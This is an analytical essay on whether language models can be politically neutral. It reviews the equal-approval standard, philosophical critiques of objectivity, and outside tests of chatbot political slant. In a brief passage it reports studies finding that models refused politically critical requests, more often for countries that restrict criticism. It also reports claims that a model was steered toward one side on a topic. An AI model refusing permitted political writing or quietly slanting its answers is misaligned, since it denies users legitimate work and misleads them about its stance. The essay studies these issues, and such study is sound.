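Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, answer that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree. They think society needs some widely used models that all sides trust, though they don't want every AI to be neutral. Their standard, maximum equal approval, calls for the answer that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. Stray proposed it a year earlier, building on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes in a way that all the main participants accept.

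In the version with two sides, *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) are their average approval of an answer *y*, from 0 to 1. The next step is to discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that remain form the "Pareto frontier", *P*. The neutral answer *y*\* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, over all *y* in *P*

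Here is an invented example with four answers to "Should abortion be legal?":

| Answer | Approval by supporters of legal abortion | Approval by opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for legal abortion | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Case against it | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both cases | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer every other answer. Of the three remaining answers, the one that presents both cases has the smallest gap, so it is chosen. The frontier check has to come first, because a developer who only minimised the gap would choose the refusal, which everybody disliked.

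Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 contested American issues. They adapted ten prompts per issue, mostly from real Reddit posts, and collected default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. They also had GPT write an answer for each side and a balanced one. The balanced answer had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 US participants rated four answers on seven questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. This produced 208,152 ratings.

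The balanced answers received an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side, and the researchers put the average difference between the sides at below 5%. Balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, while no other type of answer did so on more than 15%. Participants approved slightly more of answers that took their own side (0.74 for conservatives and 0.75 for liberals), but their approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average.

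Four of the five models leaned liberal by default. GPT's defaults had the largest gap, with 0.72 from liberals and 0.60 from conservatives. Grok's were almost even on average, at 0.61 and 0.60, because its liberal leanings on some issues, including abortion, largely offset its conservative leanings on others, such as deportation. But Grok's defaults reached the frontier on only 5% of issues.

This is the most convincing reply to the claim that neutrality is impossible, because it offers a standard that people can test instead of arguing about whether anyone can be neutral. But all the participants were American, and each saw only one answer per issue. Abortion was also among the hardest cases, with conservatives' approval 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disliking that the other side was included at all. One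 participant wrote that school vouchers have no second side, because the people who favour them "are wrong".

### What the standard leaves to judgment

Somebody still has to decide which issues are contested. Stray and colleagues picked their 20 by hand and kept to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Many real disputes mix the two. A model would have to argue for a flat earth if it gave both sides of every question on which people disagree, but leaving out every view its developer considered false could exclude the views of half the country.

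The choice of sides matters just as much. For abortion, the study divided people into those who want it legal in all or most cases and those who want it illegal in all or most cases. Someone who would allow it for fifteen weeks could fall into either group. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides from opinion data, with a method that guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group above a certain size. A group must make up half the population if there are two sides, but only a tenth if there are ten. Someone has to choose the number of sides and decide whether the population is Texas, the United States or everyone who uses the model.

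Approval is an odd measure if the purpose of a chatbot is to tell people the truth. Stray and colleagues expect participants to punish misleading arguments from their opponents, which would make answers more accurate, but they leave this for future research. They also address the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the existing balance of power. They reply that their standard gives a small group as much weight as a large one, that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

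The standard also favours the side that is harder to please. If one side distrusts AI and marks every answer 0.2 lower than it otherwise would, the model would have to lean towards that side to equalise approval, even though nothing about the issue had changed.

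## Does calling a model neutral hide whose view it expresses?

A company could train a model that passes Stray and colleagues' approval test and still mislead people by calling it neutral, for instance by not saying whose approval it had sought. The criticism that the word "neutral" hides whose view a model expresses draws on a debate about objectivity that began well before chatbots.

### The view from nowhere

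The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986). For Nagel, a view is more objective the less it depends on the particular make-up and position of the person who holds it. "This room is at 15 degrees" is more objective than "this room is cold", which depends much more on who is speaking. Nagel didn't think anyone could leave their own position behind completely. He also thought a fully detached description of the world would miss things, such as what pain feels like to the person in pain.

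Later critics use the phrase "view from nowhere" for a false claim to have such a view. In the essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988), the feminist theorist Donna Haraway called this the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Somebody chose the orbit, the sensor and the colours of a satellite photograph, even though it may look like a view from nowhere. Without rejecting objectivity, Haraway argued that we can hold people responsible for what they claim to see only if we know where they are looking from.

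The philosopher Sandra Harding explained why ordinary scientific checks don't solve the problem. Laboratories can catch each other's odd assumptions but not the ones they all share, such as the assumption in the sleeping-drug trials that men's metabolism was the norm. Harding called for "strong objectivity", in which inquirers examine their own position as part of the inquiry and start from the lives of people whom the prevailing view overlooks.

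Iris Marion Young extended the argument to politics in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), claiming that the ideal of impartiality lets a dominant group's standpoint pass as universal. This can happen without anyone lying. A model that writes "fetus" and "reproductive healthcare" will sound neutral to many people who work in hospitals and universities, where those words are ordinary. Many opponents of abortion will hear the other side's vocabulary, and in some churches "unborn child" sounds just as ordinary.

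These arguments show how easily people mistake their own view for a neutral one, but not that every description is equally partial. Nagel's idea that objectivity comes in degrees suggests that some descriptions are less partial than others.

### From bias to position

Murray-Rust and colleagues apply this tradition to language models, starting with the word "bias", which means a deviation from a standard. If a bank uses a program to approve loans, anti-discrimination law can supply the standard. If someone asks a chatbot about abortion, there is no law or correct output to compare the answer with, so people who call the answer biased don't say what it is biased relative to. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the term. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) makes the related complaint that a model takes a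 stance when it ignores social identity in interpreting a situation.

Murray-Rust and colleagues would replace the question "is this biased?" with "where is this spoken from?". They call this positionality, the social and intellectual position from which someone speaks. A model acquires its position in the same layers as its default. At each layer, the researchers distinguish between the position of the people doing the work, the behaviour those people intend, and the behaviour that results. They also note that published statements about who made a model mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators, while vendors describe themselves in terms of general virtues.

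The argument about bias proves less than its proponents suggest. It shows that anyone who calls a chatbot biased or unbiased has to name a standard. Conversation has no built-in standard, but people can choose one, as Stray and colleagues did when they chose equal approval.

They also argue that people can't contest a position once it is presented as a view from nowhere. This is true if a company says only that its model is neutral, because critics then have nothing to check. But anyone can test a specific claim, such as "our model gives both sides of these 20 issues equal space," by asking the model about those issues.

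Murray-Rust and colleagues answer two objections, one of which is that a model is not a speaker. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are a technology, like print, for using information that other people have gathered, and not really intelligent agents. Murray-Rust and colleagues agree that a model cannot take responsibility for what it produces. But they reply that people respond to the text as if somebody had said it, and often believe it more than they should, so it is useful to ask where it comes from. This seems right, and the argument hardly depends on the model being a speaker. A librarian who files books on abortion under "homicide" instead of "medicine" has taken a position, even though a library catalogue is not a speaker either.

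The other objection is that scholars developed these ideas to explain why people ignore marginalised groups, particularly Black women, and that it is wrong to apply them to corporate technology. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that they have reversed the question, asking about products that get too much credibility rather than people who get too little. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because in the original theory people gain insight from lived experience, which a model doesn't have.

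### Could a model speak from everywhere?

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere". The idea starts from Rawls's veil of ignorance, which seeks impartiality by having people reason without knowing their own identities. Real people cannot forget who they are, and a rich person who tries to reason without knowing their wealth still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A model has no class, race or childhood to forget, and its training text contains the arguments of rich and poor, colonizer and colonized, so it might approach impartiality by accumulating identities instead.

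Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and lists four ways a model could end up sounding impartial. It might reason as Rawls hoped, protecting basic liberties and the worst off, whoever they are. It might produce a statistical average of the positions in its training data. It might reproduce the norms of the educated, English-language institutions that write much of that data. Or the developer might have rewarded talk of safety, fairness and inclusion during tuning. All four could produce the same calm paragraph on abortion, but the last two are what Young warned about.

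To tell them apart, Neuman proposes giving a model no identity, then a specific one, such as rich or poor, then putting it behind a veil of ignorance, and checking whether its choices change. Some tests would use invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model cannot rely on familiar political scripts. Suppose the Taves are the poorest 10 people in a society of 1,000, and a policy would take 20 points of welfare from each of them and give everyone else one point. Someone with an equal chance of being anybody would expect to gain (990 × 1 − 10 × 20) / 1,000 = 0.79 points, and might accept. A Rawlsian would refuse, because the policy makes the worst off worse off. If the model protects the Taves but stops protecting them when they are given the name of a group that usually gets less sympathy, it is responding to the name.

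The design also compares human judgments with those of tuned models and of base models, which have only learned to predict text. If impartial-sounding answers appeared only after tuning, they would probably come from the developer's choices. Neuman announces data from this comparison in the abstract, but the draft contains no method, sample or results, so the view from everywhere remains untested.

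*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* does compare people with models, but on a different question. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice flipped depending on how the question was worded. A model with that bias could answer "no" to both "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should abortion be banned?". The last part of the study, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, compared versions of Llama 3.1, and the researchers concluded that the biases probably come from tuning for chatbot use. This is some evidence that tuning changes moral judgments, but the study doesn't test whether a model treats identities impartially.

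Other results are hard to reconcile with a single integrated view. Kirgis's *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models weigh moral concerns differently from one another and from a nationally representative human sample. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a model's moral judgments shift with the language of the question. However, Neuman, Coleman and Shah's *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the eight models broadly agreed in emphasising harm and fairness. This agreement might reflect a shared human inheritance or just similar tuning, and the researchers say they cannot distinguish the two explanations in commercial models.

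Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that this "everywhere" comes from a particular corpus, and that particular raters, vendors and deployers then shaped it. They call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman grants most of this, acknowledging that affluent and literate people write more of the text, that text about marginalised groups often comes from outsiders, and that any attempt to rebalance the data is "an act of political philosophy". The proposal's remaining claim is that a model may help people find perspectives they would have missed. That is useful, but it isn't a reason to call the model's default neutral.

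The research institute AI2 trained Delphi, an older model, on crowdsourced ethical judgments, and its makers presented its answers as reflecting a population-wide consensus. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared its answers on American social issues with those of people who used the voting-advice site ISideWith. Delphi's answers were about 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' views than to those of all users, and about 14 points further from Republicans'. It was also no less certain about divisive topics than about others. The site's users are not a representative sample, but the gap between the two parties is large.

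### Did anyone mean to hide it?

"Conceal" suggests intent, and critics often don't say whether they mean to allege it. A company deliberately conceals a slant if it knows its model leans and says it doesn't. Lopsided answers can't prove that. Proof would require evidence such as internal documents, instructions to raters, a secret system prompt written to produce the slant, or withheld test results.

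A label can also mislead without anyone intending it, as Delphi's seems to have done. To show that a label misleads, researchers need evidence that the model is slanted by some stated measure, which outside tests supply, and that the label makes people think otherwise. They could test the label's effect by showing people the same slanted answers with and without the word "neutral" and seeing whether the word made them more trusting.

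The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, may well have found an unintended slant in AI models. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports tests of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models refused 14% of requests for politically critical material about places that permit such criticism, and 34% about places that restrict it. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but not one criticising China's leader or Thailand's king. It is unclear from the refusal rates whether any company intended this. A user who gets one refusal will probably take it for general caution, because the pattern appears only when someone compares countries.

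### What companies say and what testers find

In the best-known outside test, from June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the arguments in their answers into left and right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the figures. Anthropic published its own test in 2025, and Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives those scores. The two tests used different versions of the models.

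| Developer | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Post) | "Even-handed" score (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 89% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | – |
| Gab | 50% (Arya) | – |
| Anthropic | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 95% (Opus 4.1) |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The columns seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Anthropic's test gives a model matched requests from opposing sides and checks whether it handles both equally well. A model that writes equally good speeches for and against abortion would pass even if it favoured one side when the user asked for neither, which only the Post's test checks.

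The Post's test also has weaknesses. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, answers were limited to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. Still, Gemini's answers gave both sides 93% of the time under the same limit. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so balance would mean distorting the facts. But answers from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model also opposed the death penalty, which is mainly a question of values and which most Americans have long supported, so scientific consensus can't explain all the one-sided answers.

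Testers don't agree on which way a model leans. In the Post's test, Grok gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that a month earlier, the company Forum AI had asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right. Grok's average may also hide differences between topics. On trans rights, it took only the right-leaning side in the Post's test, which matches Elon Musk's public position, and The Decoder infers that somebody steered it on purpose. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only one topic, and steering counts as concealment only if the company hides it.

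The charge that calling a model neutral hides whose view it expresses is weaker when companies publish their models' principles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Anthropic has also acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so it is not claiming that its model has no point of view. But published principles describe how companies intend their models to behave. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which models commonly failed to follow their constitutions, and they note that most platforms tell their models to keep the system prompt secret.

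### Do the critics have a view from nowhere?

If every view comes from somewhere, that claim does too. Murray-Rust and colleagues write from feminist theory and from an outlook that values keeping many different worlds open over reaching a consensus. Many people would reject that outlook, including some whose religion teaches that there is one truth.

Harding answers that critics must examine their own position too. Critics who do so claim no exemption, which meets the charge of inconsistency. This doesn't make all views equally good. Haraway dismissed relativism as "being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", which would also be a fair objection to the simplest version of Neuman's idea. Some criticisms also don't depend on the critic's position. Anyone can check whether a filter removed African-American English from a corpus, whatever they think of feminist theory. That check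 is more objective in Nagel's sense, so the critics need his degrees of objectivity as much as the defenders of neutrality do.

Harding's advice to start from overlooked lives helps less in the abortion debate. One side would start from women who cannot get an abortion, and the other from the fetus, which cannot speak. Choosing either starting point means taking a position on the question in dispute.

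### Could disclosure replace neutrality?

Some scholars want companies to state a model's position openly. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Conti and Seele to tell users about a system's remaining biases in an "AI Positionality Statement". Hindi (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, also wants companies to make their value systems clear.

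A declared position can also mislead. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A conservative who trusted the declaration might have been less wary than someone using a chatbot that declared nothing. Companies can disclose only what they know about their models, so statements of position need outside testing as much as claims of neutrality do.

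Even accurate disclosure helps only people who read it and can act on it. Newspaper readers who know a paper's politics can discount its coverage or buy another paper. Disclosure could work the same way for a person choosing among several chatbots. It helps much less when people who disagree have to share one model. If a benefits office used a chatbot that openly favoured legal abortion, opponents would know its position but still have to use it. They would want it to treat them fairly, and the office would need a standard of even-handedness that it could publish and let them check.
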